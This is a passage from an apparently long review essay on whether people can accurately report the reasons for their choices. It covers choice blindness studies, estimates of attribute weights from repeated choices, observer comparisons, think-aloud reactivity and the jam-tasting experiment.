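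The word counts are less persuasive because such measures are poor at separating true statements from false ones. Johansson et al. point out that even finely tuned software can tell lies from truth by their wording only about 60–65% of the time, and untrained people do no better than chance. Confabulators may be even harder to detect than liars, because they believe what they are saying. In the researchers' favour, the same methods were sensitive enough to find many differences between the men's and women's explanations.

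Still, if invented explanations are as detailed and confident as ordinary ones, detail and confidence are poor evidence that someone knows their reason.

To look more directly for the source of the explanations, Vogel scanned people's brains while they explained swapped choices. Explaining them involved a network of brain areas that people also use to work out what others are thinking. He takes this as support for the view that people understand themselves by interpretation, which Carruthers shares. The finding is suggestive, but someone explaining himself to an experimenter may well be thinking about what the experimenter will understand, even if he knows his reason directly. The study was also still an unpublished manuscript when the thesis appeared.

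### An interview with the photograph face down

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people could do better with help. They repeated the experiment with 30 engineering and management students, who could take as long as they liked to choose. After two of the three swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in roughly the usual way. After the other, he handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them look at it.

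The interviewer asked the participant to go back to the moment when the photographs appeared, to hear the question again and see the faces as they had looked then. He then asked questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What do you look at first?", but never asked why they had made their choice. If the participant started to justify the choice or talk about their habits in general, he steered them back to what they had just done.

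Participants detected 80% of the swaps that followed an interview and 33% of the others. Counting only those who noticed as soon as they saw the photograph, the figures were 32% and 10%. The rest of the detections emerged from questions at the end of the experiment. (The paper gives slightly different numbers of trials in different places, with 24 or 25 interviews, but this hardly affects the result.)

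In this study, the rate rose from 33% to 80%. People sometimes give the starting figure as about 20%, but that seems to be the corrected rate from the 2005 experiment, in which most participants had only two or five seconds to choose. The study's own 33% is a fairer comparison. The increase is still large, although there are several reasons to be cautious about what caused it.

The interviewer knew which choices were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using one who didn't, but decided against it, partly to stay close to the original procedure. They checked that he hadn't suggested anything about the faces, and argued that he could hardly bias the result by wanting people to remember, since helping them remember was the purpose of the interview. But he could still have conveyed that the photograph was special, and people could also have inferred this from being interviewed about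 it for half an hour.

The researchers also describe interviews only after swapped choices, so they can't say how often an interviewed participant would have rejected a photograph he really had chosen. People do make this kind of mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected the face they wanted when they had reached it through a wrong movement.

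More importantly for the question of reasons, the study measured whether people noticed that they were holding the wrong photograph, which only requires remembering the face. A participant who chose a woman for her smile may sincerely believe that he chose her for her eyes, and still see at once that the photograph shows someone else. The interview repeatedly asked people to picture the faces, so it very likely helped them remember.

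The interviews produced much richer accounts, averaging about 2,900 words compared with about 200. One participant said, "I look at her globally, then I zoom on the mouth". An eye-tracker could show whether his gaze moved to the mouth, but not whether he preferred her because of it. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with the right guidance. They may be right, but a higher detection rate is mainly evidence of better memory.

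Researchers could also leave the photograph face down and ask, "Why did you choose her?" If people then mentioned features of the woman they had chosen, and made mistakes only when looking at the other photograph, that would suggest the photograph was causing the errors. Giving another group a long conversation about something else would help separate the effect of the interview from that of the delay. No independent replication of the interview result seems to have been published.

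### Noticing without saying so

All these detection rates depend on people admitting that they noticed the swap. In their commentary on the 2006 paper, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that participants might suspect a mismatch but be unwilling to tell the experimenter. The Lund researchers replied that many participants were astonished to learn about the trick, which would be odd if they had already known.

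*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested the suggestion. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped 8 of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then explained the trick and showed them a sheet with all the pairs. This time participants picked out 84% of the swaps, and on average each wrongly picked fewer than one unswapped pair.

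Ten of the 41 had reported nothing during the experiment, yet they identified the swapped pairs about as well as everyone else. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened more after swaps than on ordinary trials, including after swaps that people didn't report at the time. This alone doesn't prove that people knew what had happened, since pupils can react to something a person hasn't consciously noticed. Picking out the swaps later doesn't prove it either, because someone who sees both pictures again might work out which one he must have chosen. But 30 of the 41 mentioned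 the changes before the researchers explained the trick, when asked only whether they had noticed anything special.

That last result is very different from the 2005 one, where a similarly open question at the end of the experiment would have added only one detection. The computer version had more swaps and no sleight of hand, and it showed each picture for five seconds before people had to explain their choice. So its result gives good reason to distrust silence about a swap as a measure of choice blindness, but it doesn't show that most people in the original experiment were pretending.

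Whether people report a swap also seems to depend on how much they trust the situation. In the three experiments in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, participants were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. This fits Vogel's proposal that detection takes two steps, in which an automatic process registers that something is wrong and the person then reasons about what could explain it. A participant may decide that he misremembered or pointed to the wrong face if the experimenter seems competent, but he can more easily blame an experimenter who seems careless. The finding is equally compatible with people noticing just as often but feeling freer to say so.

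Vogel separates these explanations by telling people about the swaps in advance and asking them to look out for them. Participants then have no reason to be polite or to assume that they should play along. Vogel found that people still missed some of the swaps, although the Lund researchers had written in 2005 that they had "no doubt" most people would spot them immediately if warned.

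## Can the real reason be worked out from a person's choices?

Swapping a photograph can show that a person's stated reason is false, but not what the true reason is. Other researchers have tried to work out the true reason from people's choices. A single choice reveals little, because a woman who rents a bright flat near her office could have wanted the light or the location. But if she chooses between a hundred pairs of flats and nearly always takes the closer one, whether it is bright or dark, location evidently matters to her and light doesn't. A researcher can estimate how much each feature matters to her and compare the estimates with what she says.

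### From choices to weights

Suppose a researcher scores flats from 0 to 1 on closeness to work, cheapness and light, with 1 as the best. The standard model assumes that a flat's value to someone is a weighted sum of its scores:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

Each *x* is one of the flat's scores, and each *w* is the person's attribute weight for it. With invented numbers:

| | Her weight | Flat A | Flat B | Weight × (A − B) |
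|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.56 |
| Cheapness | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.01 |
| Value | | 0.92 | 0.62 | +0.30 |

Flat A is worth more to her, but people misread things and get bored, so they don't take the better option every time. The model therefore turns the two values into a probability of choosing A:

*P*(A) = exp(*βV*(A)) / [exp(*βV*(A)) + exp(*βV*(B))]

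Here exp(*z*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*, and *β* represents how closely her choices follow the values. If *β* is 0, she takes flat A 50% of the time. If it is 5, she takes flat A 82% of the time, and if it is 20, more than 99% of the time.

The researcher doesn't know the weights, so he works backwards from the choices. Suppose *β* is 5 and he wonders whether she gives closeness 0.5 and cheapness 0.8, instead of the other way round. With those weights she would take flat A only 43% of the time. If she takes it, that choice favours the original weights by 82 to 43, or nearly two to one. Ten choices that each favoured them this much would make the odds nearly 700 to one. In practice a computer compares a very large number of possible weights in this way.

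This only works if the attributes vary separately. If every flat near the office were also bright, no number of choices could show whether a person cared about closeness or light. Researchers usually make up the options to avoid this problem.

### A woman who cares about one thing

Now suppose the woman ignores rent and light and always takes the closer flat, even if it is only slightly closer. A researcher who assumes that everyone adds up all the attributes can misread her. The table shows four of her choices and how likely each would be under three descriptions of her, with *β* set to 10.

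| Pair | Advantage in closeness of the flat she took | Its advantage in cheapness | Weighs closeness only | Weighs both equally (0.5 each) | Always takes the closer flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 95% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 98% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 73% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.3 | Over 99% | 82% | Over 99% |
| All four | | | 68% | 72% | Over 99% |

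The last description is the true one, and it fits almost perfectly. But a researcher who considers only weighted sums has to pick between the other two, and equal weighting fits slightly better because, in the third pair, the flat she took was barely closer but much cheaper. This makes it look as though rent influenced her, so when she says she cared only about distance, he will mark her wrong.

More choices would largely solve the problem in this example, because she would keep choosing closer flats even when they cost much more. But with only a few choices, the wrong model can make an accurate report look inaccurate.

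Researchers have compared reported weights with estimated ones since at least the 1970s. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus statistical importance weights*, took their results as strong evidence that people are aware of their own cognitive processes. Later results were more mixed. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, report that weights measured in different ways typically correlate at about 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They add that most of those studies were designed to compare ways of measuring preferences, not to test self-knowledge.

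### A hundred choices between homes or films

In 2025, Morris, Carlson, Kober and Crockett published *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which argues that studies from the 1970s and 1980s misjudged people's awareness by assuming that everyone uses a full weighted sum. Their own method allows for three common shortcuts:

- basing every choice on a single attribute;
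- giving the same weight to every attribute that counts at all;
- noticing only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much.

The first two can't be combined, because someone who uses only one attribute has nothing to weigh equally. That leaves three ways to treat the weights (graded, equal, or all on one attribute) and two ways to treat the scores (counting how much better one option is, or only which is better), which makes six possible methods.

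In each of three experiments, the researchers recruited 300 Americans online. Each person made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. In the first two experiments, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. In the third, they were real films, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. People had to wait seven seconds before each choice, to discourage them from clicking through. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't mention that they would have to report it.

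Afterwards, people read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done. They also reported their weights in three formats, by rating how much each attribute had counted, ticking the ones they had cared about, and naming the one they had used most.

A computer then estimated which method and weights best explained each person's choices. A full weighted sum can reproduce a single-attribute rule by setting eight weights to zero, so picking the method with the closest fit would favour the weighted sum unfairly. The researchers therefore scored each method by how well it predicted the choices on average across all the weights it allows, which penalises flexible methods. In tests on simulated people whose method was known, this approach identified the right shortcuts more than 80% of the time and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real participants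 seemed to have used the full weighted sum.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
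| Named their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row of correlations matters because about half of the people choosing homes and 15% of those choosing films used a single attribute. The researchers compared such a person's weights mainly with the one attribute she had named, so her correlation was 1 if she named the right one and about −0.13 if she named any of the other eight. Most named the right one, which raises the average. But the correlations without these people are still high, at least for homes.

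Someone could also score well just by knowing which attributes she had ignored, without knowing how she ranked the rest. To check for this, the researchers count only each person's top three attributes in the third row. The correlations fall, but not by much for homes.

People's accuracy also varied a great deal, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because a correlation across only nine attributes is imprecise. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including how introspective people said they were, reliably predicted accuracy.

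Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. So the results surprised people who knew the field, which makes it less likely that the task was obviously too easy, though it doesn't show that the results are right.

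The scientists predicted, on average, that 36% of people would name their full method, which was almost exactly right. The researchers compare the actual figures of 35%, 36% and 47% with a chance rate of one in six, since there were six methods. This comparison makes the participants look better than it should, because 40% of people used the full weighted sum, so someone who always denied using any shortcut would be right about 40% of the time. The participants' average across the three experiments was 39%. Their answers were still somewhat informative, as people who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who hadn't. But the evidence that people know their method is much weaker than the evidence that they know their weights.

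### Paid observers did worse

A high correlation doesn't show that anyone introspected, because people could have inferred their weights from their own choices or from common knowledge. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited observers and matched each with one person from the first home experiment or the film experiment. The observer saw all 100 of that person's choices, clicked the same buttons, and answered the same questions about how the person had chosen. Unlike the original participants, observers earned more for accurate answers.

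The observers still did worse. Their average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes (to about 0.63) and by 0.25 for films (to about 0.32). The people who had made the choices were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the full method correctly. This is better evidence than the comparison with one in six, because an observer could also have guessed the most common method.

The observers scored 0.63 for homes using common sense and a record of the choices. Without this comparison, someone might attribute the original participants' score of 0.80 entirely to introspection.

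The observers saw the same choices that the computer used to extract the weights, but they couldn't do the statistics in their heads. The people who had made the choices probably couldn't either, and must have had some other source of information.

### Did they already know what they liked?

That source could be as ordinary as long-standing knowledge of their own tastes. A woman who has always hated traffic noise can say so before she sees any homes, and will do better than an observer who has never met her.

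Morris and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that such background knowledge can't explain everything:

- Observers who were more like their partner in demographic terms were no more accurate, although they might be expected to share more of the partner's beliefs about what people like them want.
- People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their weights, although they had more past choices to learn from.
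- Choosing from a table of attributes is not much like choosing a real home or film, so memories of earlier choices might not help.

The first two are useful negative results, but neither bears on the case of the woman who hates noise. Another woman of her age and income may sleep happily beside a motorway, and she could have learned that she hates noise from one bad year in one flat. The third reason is weaker still, because "traffic nearby" means the same thing in an artificial table as it does on a street.

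A more direct check would be to ask people for their weights before the first choice, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested for the stockbroker. If later reports matched the choices better than these initial ones did, people would have learned something while choosing, and observers could help establish whether people could have learned it from the choices alone.

Because their reasons aren't conclusive, the researchers also propose a stronger test, in which they would change how people choose in a way those people could not have predicted. They note that subtle visual cues can influence choices of this kind. Suppose the rent's average weight is 0.3 when it is printed at the bottom of the table and 0.5 when it is printed at the top, though people asked beforehand expect no difference. One group sees the rent at the top and another sees it at the bottom. Both groups should have the same long-standing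 beliefs about how much they care about rent, so if the first group reports a weight about 0.2 higher, those beliefs can't explain the difference.

People in the first group would not have to know that the layout had influenced them. The layout is a hidden cause, like Professor Moody's bad mood, and they would only have to report that rent counted for more. However, they might work this out by noticing that they had been picking cheap flats. The test would therefore still need observers, and the evidence for introspection would be that the choosers detected more of the change than the observers did. Such a result would be hard to explain without introspection, although Carruthers could still point to private clues, such as a twinge of worry at each high rent.

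### Reports of motives

Carlson's 2023 preprint, *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, used a similar approach to test how well people know how much they care about others. Its five experiments, with 2,191 people, also covered motives unrelated to helping others, where people have less reason to flatter themselves. People's reports of those motives were also accurate.

Only one of the five experiments included observers. The two that shifted people's preferences resemble the test that Morris and colleagues propose. But a shift is good evidence of introspection only if people couldn't have guessed it. For instance, if an experimenter makes someone's game partner look selfish, anyone could predict that the person will become less generous to that partner.

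In a smaller project, *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, Carlson, Yu and Crockett had 71 people choose between money for themselves and money for a charity, and say how strongly they wanted each. The researchers called these reports inferences, whereas the larger project calls similar reports introspection, and either word might be right.

### Why did people choosing schools do worse?

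Cash and Oppenheimer used what looks like the same method but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In four studies, people made 14 choices between three imaginary schools, described by attributes such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, depending on the study and how people gave their answers. Parents of teenagers did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents. The researchers concluded that people did not know how much weight they had placed on the attributes.

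These correlations are not comparable with the 0.80 for homes. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across the nine attributes, which measures whether someone knows that size mattered more to her than the kitchen. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation for each attribute across all the people, which measures whether those who claim to care most about graduation rates really do care about them more than others do. The two can come apart completely, as with these three invented people:

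| | Estimated weights: closeness, rent, light | Stated weights: closeness, rent, light |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50%, 30%, 20% | 54%, 28%, 18% |
| Beth | 52%, 29%, 19% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Cara | 54%, 28%, 18% | 52%, 29%, 19% |

Each woman is accurate to within four percentage points, and each has a correlation above 0.99 across the attributes. But across the three women, the correlation for closeness is −0.5, because Ann claims to care about it the most of the three and actually cares about it the least. The same is true of rent and light.

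Both calculations are legitimate. People score higher on the first if they know what nearly everyone cares about, which is one reason the study of homes and films needed observers. The second removes whatever everyone shares, so a correlation of about 0.5 can't come just from common beliefs about schools. In that respect the correlation is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the researchers' conclusion suggests, although it could still come from people's long-standing knowledge of their own tastes.

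The small number of choices also limits how high the correlation can go. Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of someone's weights, so even a person with perfect self-knowledge will seem to make mistakes. Cash and Oppenheimer allowed for this by simulating people who chose exactly according to their stated weights. In the first study the simulated people averaged only 0.79. The real participants' 0.52 should be compared with that figure rather than with 1, but it is still well below it.

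The gap looks smaller in their second paper, *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), in which 239 people chose between homes on two occasions, a day or two apart. The weights people stated on the two occasions correlated at 0.76 on average, but the weights estimated from their choices correlated at only 0.47. Two imperfect measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is √(0.76 × 0.47), or about 0.60. Stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 on the first occasion and 0.53 on the second, not far below that limit.

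That calculation treats all the inconsistency in the estimates as measurement error. Cash and Oppenheimer think much of it comes from people applying their preferences differently on the two days. If so, the estimates are more accurate than the calculation suggests, and measurement error explains less of people's failure to match them.

The researchers then tried the task with homes, jobs, romantic partners and colleges, again simulating people with perfect self-knowledge. The simulated people averaged 0.59 to 0.65 and the real ones 0.48 to 0.51, but the difference was statistically significant only for homes. By another measure, the stated and estimated weights favoured different options in 14% to 17% of real people's choices, compared with 6% to 7% of the simulated people's.

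Another result from the two-day study suggests that the stated weights were quite good. The weights people stated on the first day predicted 82% of their choices on the second day, nearly as many as the 84% predicted by weights estimated from their first-day choices. Guessing between three homes would get 33% right.

The two teams disagree about how many choices to use. Cash and Oppenheimer worry that making people choose a hundred times or more tires them and pushes them towards simple rules they wouldn't normally use. That might explain why half of the people choosing homes in the 2025 experiments relied on one attribute. A simple rule is easier to report, so a long task may improve people's knowledge of their reasons by making those reasons simpler. But people who used several attributes were also accurate, and fourteen choices are too few to reliably identify someone who uses only one.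 Cash and Oppenheimer's estimates never gave a single attribute more than about 70% of the weight, partly because their method pulls each person's estimates towards the group average. Someone who truthfully reported giving one attribute 100% of the weight would therefore appear inaccurate.

The obvious experiment is to apply both analyses to the same people's choices and vary how many choices they make. *Worth the Weight*, a later preprint, reports new data from giving the Cash and Oppenheimer task to 436 people as well as to language models. But no independent replication of the 2025 observer comparison seems to have been published.

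### A weight is not yet a reason

All these results depend on treating the estimated weights as the ground truth. The model behind the 2025 estimates assumes that a person uses the same weights and method for all 100 choices, and that attributes don't interact. The model would therefore misdescribe someone who accepts a small home only if it has a big garden. Morris and colleagues say they checked these assumptions and found no strong violations. They also argue that any errors in the model add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than the reported figures.

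That argument holds if the errors are random, but a wrong model can also make a wrong report look right. Suppose a woman goes only by closeness in her first 50 choices and only by rent in the next 50. The model allows only one set of weights, so it gives closeness and rent about equal weight. She says, "I weighed up closeness and rent", and gets a high score. But she never weighed one against the other, and for each choice she names a consideration she didn't act on.

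Cash and Oppenheimer point out that some people may not use weights, and may instead go by an overall impression or a gut reaction. The weights estimated in the study fit over 90% of people's choices, but this shows only that weights can describe the choices, "even if that's not necessarily how they thought" they were choosing. A weight may be like a driver's average speed, which correctly summarises the journey even if she never drove at that speed.

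Even if a person does use weights, the attribute with the largest weight may not be the reason for a particular choice. The woman in the first table gives closeness a weight of 0.8 and cheapness a weight of 0.5, and takes flat A over flat B 82% of the time. The other 18% of the time she takes flat B, which is further from work, so closeness can't be her reason. The reason is more likely the rent, although rent usually matters less to her. If she says so, she is probably right, but an experimenter who only checks which attribute has the largest weight will mark her wrong.

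Conversely, people could fail to report their weights accurately and still know their reasons, because they can know which factors they used without knowing how much each one counted.

The weights can still help identify reasons if the experimenter uses them to select particular choices. In the first table, closeness is the only attribute that favours flat A. If she prefers A and the three attributes are all she had to go on, closeness was very likely her reason. But anyone could work that out by looking at the two flats.

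A harder question would be why someone chose a flat that was both closer and cheaper than its rival. Suppose a woman's other 99 choices give closeness a large weight and rent a weight near zero. An observer who doesn't know those choices would have to guess which advantage moved her. If she says "it's closer", she has probably named her reason, whereas "it's cheaper" is probably a consideration that she noticed but didn't act on. She could still have worked out her answer from her earlier choices or from what she knows about her tastes, so this question has the same weakness as the reports of weights. But she would be explaining one choice, and the experimenter could check her explanation against the other 99.

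## What are the best conditions for reporting a reason, and how far are they from ordinary life?

An experimenter can check a person's stated reasons against a hundred choices made from a table of attributes, but hardly anyone chooses a flat that way. Experimenters accept the artificiality partly to give people a fair chance of being right. Psychologists have proposed conditions for accurate reports that are more specific than attention, honesty and a prompt, clear question, and have tested some of them.

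### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of which reports to trust. People can report what they have just been attending to, because it is still in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items at a time. They can't report steps that never entered short-term memory. A woman who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can tell you that she first got 315, from 7 times 45. But when she adds 3 to 4, the answer comes to her without any steps she could report. As people practice a task, they do more of it without reportable steps.

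The theory divides reports into three levels:

- At Level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words, such as "three hundred and fifteen".
- At Level 2, they put into words something they were attending to in another form, such as a mental picture.
- At Level 3, they pick out thoughts of a particular kind, or work out something they weren't attending to, such as an explanation.

Ericsson and Simon expected the first two levels to slow people down a little without changing what they do. Level 3 can change what they do because it makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored.

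A request for reasons belongs to Level 3. While the flat-hunter is deciding, she can mutter "ten minutes' walk, nice kitchen, the other one's cheaper" without explaining anything. If a researcher then asks why she chose the second flat, she may have to infer the answer. Ericsson and Simon thought that in many activities people may have no direct access to their reasons, or no access at all. So their defence of verbal reports, the best known, mainly covers reports of thoughts rather than reasons.

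Ericsson and Simon also thought the wording of a question matters. If a researcher asks "Did you use this as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything, so it is better evidence if the person mentions the subgoal unprompted. A question about one occasion is better than "How did you do these tasks?", which invites people to theorise. By that standard, asking someone to sum up a hundred choices in nine weights is a poor method, yet people did rather well at it. Perhaps they had deliberately followed a rule and remembered it, which Ericsson and Simon allow for.

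### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

Reactivity is the change in a mental process caused by observing or reporting it. Russo, Johnson and Stephens tested for it in *The validity of verbal protocols* (1989) by having 24 students do four kinds of task, some in silence and some while thinking aloud.

| Task | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two gambles | 20 percentage points higher | 22% longer |
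| Adding three three-digit numbers | 14 percentage points lower | 7% longer |
| Solving anagrams | No reliable change | 44% longer |
| Completing visual patterns | No reliable change | 7% longer |

The result for the gambles is a problem for Ericsson and Simon, whose theory implied that talking would not affect performance on them. In one problem, students might have to choose between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30, picking the one with the higher expected payoff, which is the second by about eleven cents. Doing this properly requires tedious multiplication. Russo and colleagues speculated that students took fewer shortcuts when they knew someone was listening.

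If that is right, thinking aloud changed what the students based their choices on. A student who silently picks whichever gamble has the better odds might do the multiplication when she has to think aloud, and say so. Her report would be accurate about that choice but misleading about the choices she makes in silence.

Only six students did each task under each condition, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. Researchers have since pooled 94 comparisons with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud made no detectable difference to performance on average, while describing or explaining one's thoughts tended to improve it. That fits Ericsson and Simon's theory well. But an average of zero can result from gains on some tasks and losses on others. The 1989 experiment also showed no significant difference across its four tasks combined. Russo and colleagues recommend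 running a silent group alongside the talking one for each new task, which seems sensible.

A researcher can avoid interrupting people by asking them afterwards, but by then they have forgotten some of what they were thinking. Students who thought aloud about the visual patterns made about 18 statements per puzzle, while those who reported afterwards, with only their answer in front of them, made about 5. If people are shown the problem again, they may solve it again instead of remembering how they solved it the first time. In the addition task, students who saw the numbers again made more statements (13.3) than those who had talked while adding (10.1). Some of them were probably redoing the sum and describing that.

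### Listing reasons for liking jam

The best-known example of reactivity to a question about reasons comes from Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, who asked students to taste jam. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who demonstrate the experiment on video, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Each student tastes five jams, which experts have ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th.
2. Half the students write down why they like or dislike each jam. The others write down why they chose their college major.
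3. The experimenter throws both sets of answers away, so nobody has to defend what they wrote.
4. A second experimenter, who doesn't know which group a student is in, asks for an anonymous rating of each jam from 1 to 9.

The ratings of students who had written about their majors agreed fairly well with the experts' rankings, with an average correlation of nearly 0.6. Among those who had listed reasons for liking or disliking the jams, the average correlation was below 0.2 and not reliably different from zero. Wilson and Schooler thought that these students had focused on features that were easy to describe but had little to do with how much they liked the jam.

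A student can enjoy the jam that experts ranked 45th without being mistaken, because their ranking doesn't determine what she likes. The experiment also doesn't show that the students' reasons were false, since asking for a reason can make the answer true. Suppose a student enjoys a jam, writes "lumpy" because it is easy to say, and then marks the jam down for being lumpy. Lumpiness wasn't her reason for anything while she was tasting, but it is a good explanation of her rating.

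This matters a great deal if a researcher asks about reasons before a choice or between choices, and less if a shopper has already chosen her stockings. Even a gentle instruction can have some effect. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people knew they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and some may have chosen more methodically because of it.

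No large direct replication of the jam study seems to have been published, so the size of its effect is uncertain. A related and bolder claim, that people make better complicated choices when distracted than when they think, has not held up well. In one experiment, 60% of distracted people picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought it over. But *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reports that an analysis of 17 data sets found little evidence for the effect, which was largest in the smallest studies. People who could stop thinking whenever they liked did as well as the distracted ones. I suspect that some of the harm comes from having to keep thinking after running out of relevant things to consider, as a student with a form to fill in may have to. These findings don't refute the jam study, because being distracted is different from writing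 about one's college major.

### Four criteria for a fair question

Newell and Shanks argue that many supposed demonstrations of unconscious influence only show that researchers asked badly. They give four criteria for a good measure of awareness.

The measure should be **reliable**, meaning that things that don't affect the choice, such as a wish to please the experimenter, shouldn't affect the answer. The power saw study probably doesn't meet this condition, because some students may have blamed the noise only out of politeness.

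The question should be **relevant**, meaning that it asks what people actually based their choice on. Newell and Shanks think the question about the stockings' position fails this test. Suppose shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and switched to the new pair whenever it was no worse than the last. With four identical pairs, they would all end up with the one on the right, even though they were comparing quality. Saying that position influenced them would be like saying that the day of the week influenced someone who viewed flats from Monday to Thursday and took Thursday's.

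I think this defence only partly works. Comparing quality explains why the shopper was willing to switch, but the pairs tied, and her habit of switching on a tie took her to the right-hand end. If she says that the last pair was better made, she leaves out the habit and claims a difference in quality that her rule didn't require.

**Immediacy** means asking during the choice, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards. In a 2003 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people learned from feedback which of several ability tests predicted whether someone would suit a job. They then made 40 more predictions without feedback before rating how relevant each test was, and did all this for three different jobs in which the tests had the same labels, A to F. It isn't surprising that some of them couldn't say which test had mattered where. Lagnado and colleagues instead asked people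 after every single prediction how much they had relied on each clue. These ratings agreed strongly with the weights estimated from the predictions, and asking for them didn't change how accurate the predictions were. (People could still have relied on different clues and been right just as often.)

Finally, a **sensitive** measure gives people every chance to show what they know. In a well-known gambling game, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay $50 and make money. Bechara and colleagues asked players every so often to tell "all you know about what is going on in this game". Nobody seemed to have a hunch about the good decks before the 30th card. Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck and to say which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. By the 20th card, 85% named a good deck.

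Sher and Winkielman (2014), commenting on the review, agree that studies of unconscious influence are only as convincing as their measures of awareness. The four criteria are a useful checklist, but they conflict with one another. Asking immediately may disturb the choice. A more sensitive question also gives more of a hint, and someone who has to rate four decks may work out which is best while rating them. Relevance is the hardest to meet, since a researcher has to know how the shopper decided before she can tell which question is relevant.

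How the question is asked can make a large difference, even among professionals. Thirteen stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to each of eight facts about a stock, and their answers correlated at only 0.34 with the weights estimated from their judgements. In another study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of weights, one of which was their own, and picked the three that seemed most familiar. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, though a colleague who knew how a doctor prescribes might also have recognised the chart. In a third study, researchers interviewed 19 flight instructors at length about how they judged. For 12 of them, the policies they described predicted their judgements better than the statistical weights did. So a low score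 may mean that people can't put what they know into numbers.

### Would people do better if they tried harder?

The founders of experimental psychology would not have expected an untrained shopper to be good at observing their own experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Wilhelm Wundt supposedly disregarded anyone with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and that Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual. They were partly responding to Auguste Comte, who had argued in 1830 that a thinker can't split himself in two and watch himself reason. William James thought it was enough to look back on the experience immediately afterwards.

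Training produced good agreement on some matters, such as how faint a sound can be before people stop hearing it. It didn't settle the laboratories' disagreement about whether people can think without mental images, because each side had experts and neither had an independent way to check their reports. Training can also be a drawback when studying reasons, since a person who has learned what to look for may report what she has learned, like the stockbroker reciting his rules.

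Attention is also hard to guarantee. People are not especially good at noticing that their minds have wandered, so someone may sincerely say she was concentrating on the flats when she wasn't.

A common objection to the classic experiments is that people who confabulate may be able to find their real reasons but don't make the effort. A shopper in a hurry has no motive to examine her mind, and she can end the interview by saying "it looked nice". The objection has some merit. The long interview that helped people detect swapped photographs suggests that patient questioning can bring out more than a quick "why?" does, at least from memory.

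But effort doesn't always help. Most of Maier's participants didn't mention the swinging cord even after persistent questioning. The students who listed reasons for liking jam also made more effort than the others, and this seems to have changed their ratings.

Researchers could test the objection by paying for accuracy. After people had made a hundred choices between homes, researchers would offer half of them a bonus for reporting their weights correctly. The offer has to come after the choices, or people might choose in a simple way that is easy to report. If the bonus improved their reports, lack of effort was part of the problem. If the same bonus improved observers' guesses just as much, the extra effort probably went into inference.

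### How would anyone know which conditions are best?

All this advice assumes that we can tell good conditions from bad ones. For reasons, there is a circle:

1. Conditions are optimal if people report their reasons more accurately in them than in other conditions.
2. To find out where people are more accurate, a researcher has to compare their reports with their real reasons.
3. But she wanted optimal conditions in the first place because she couldn't establish people's real reasons.

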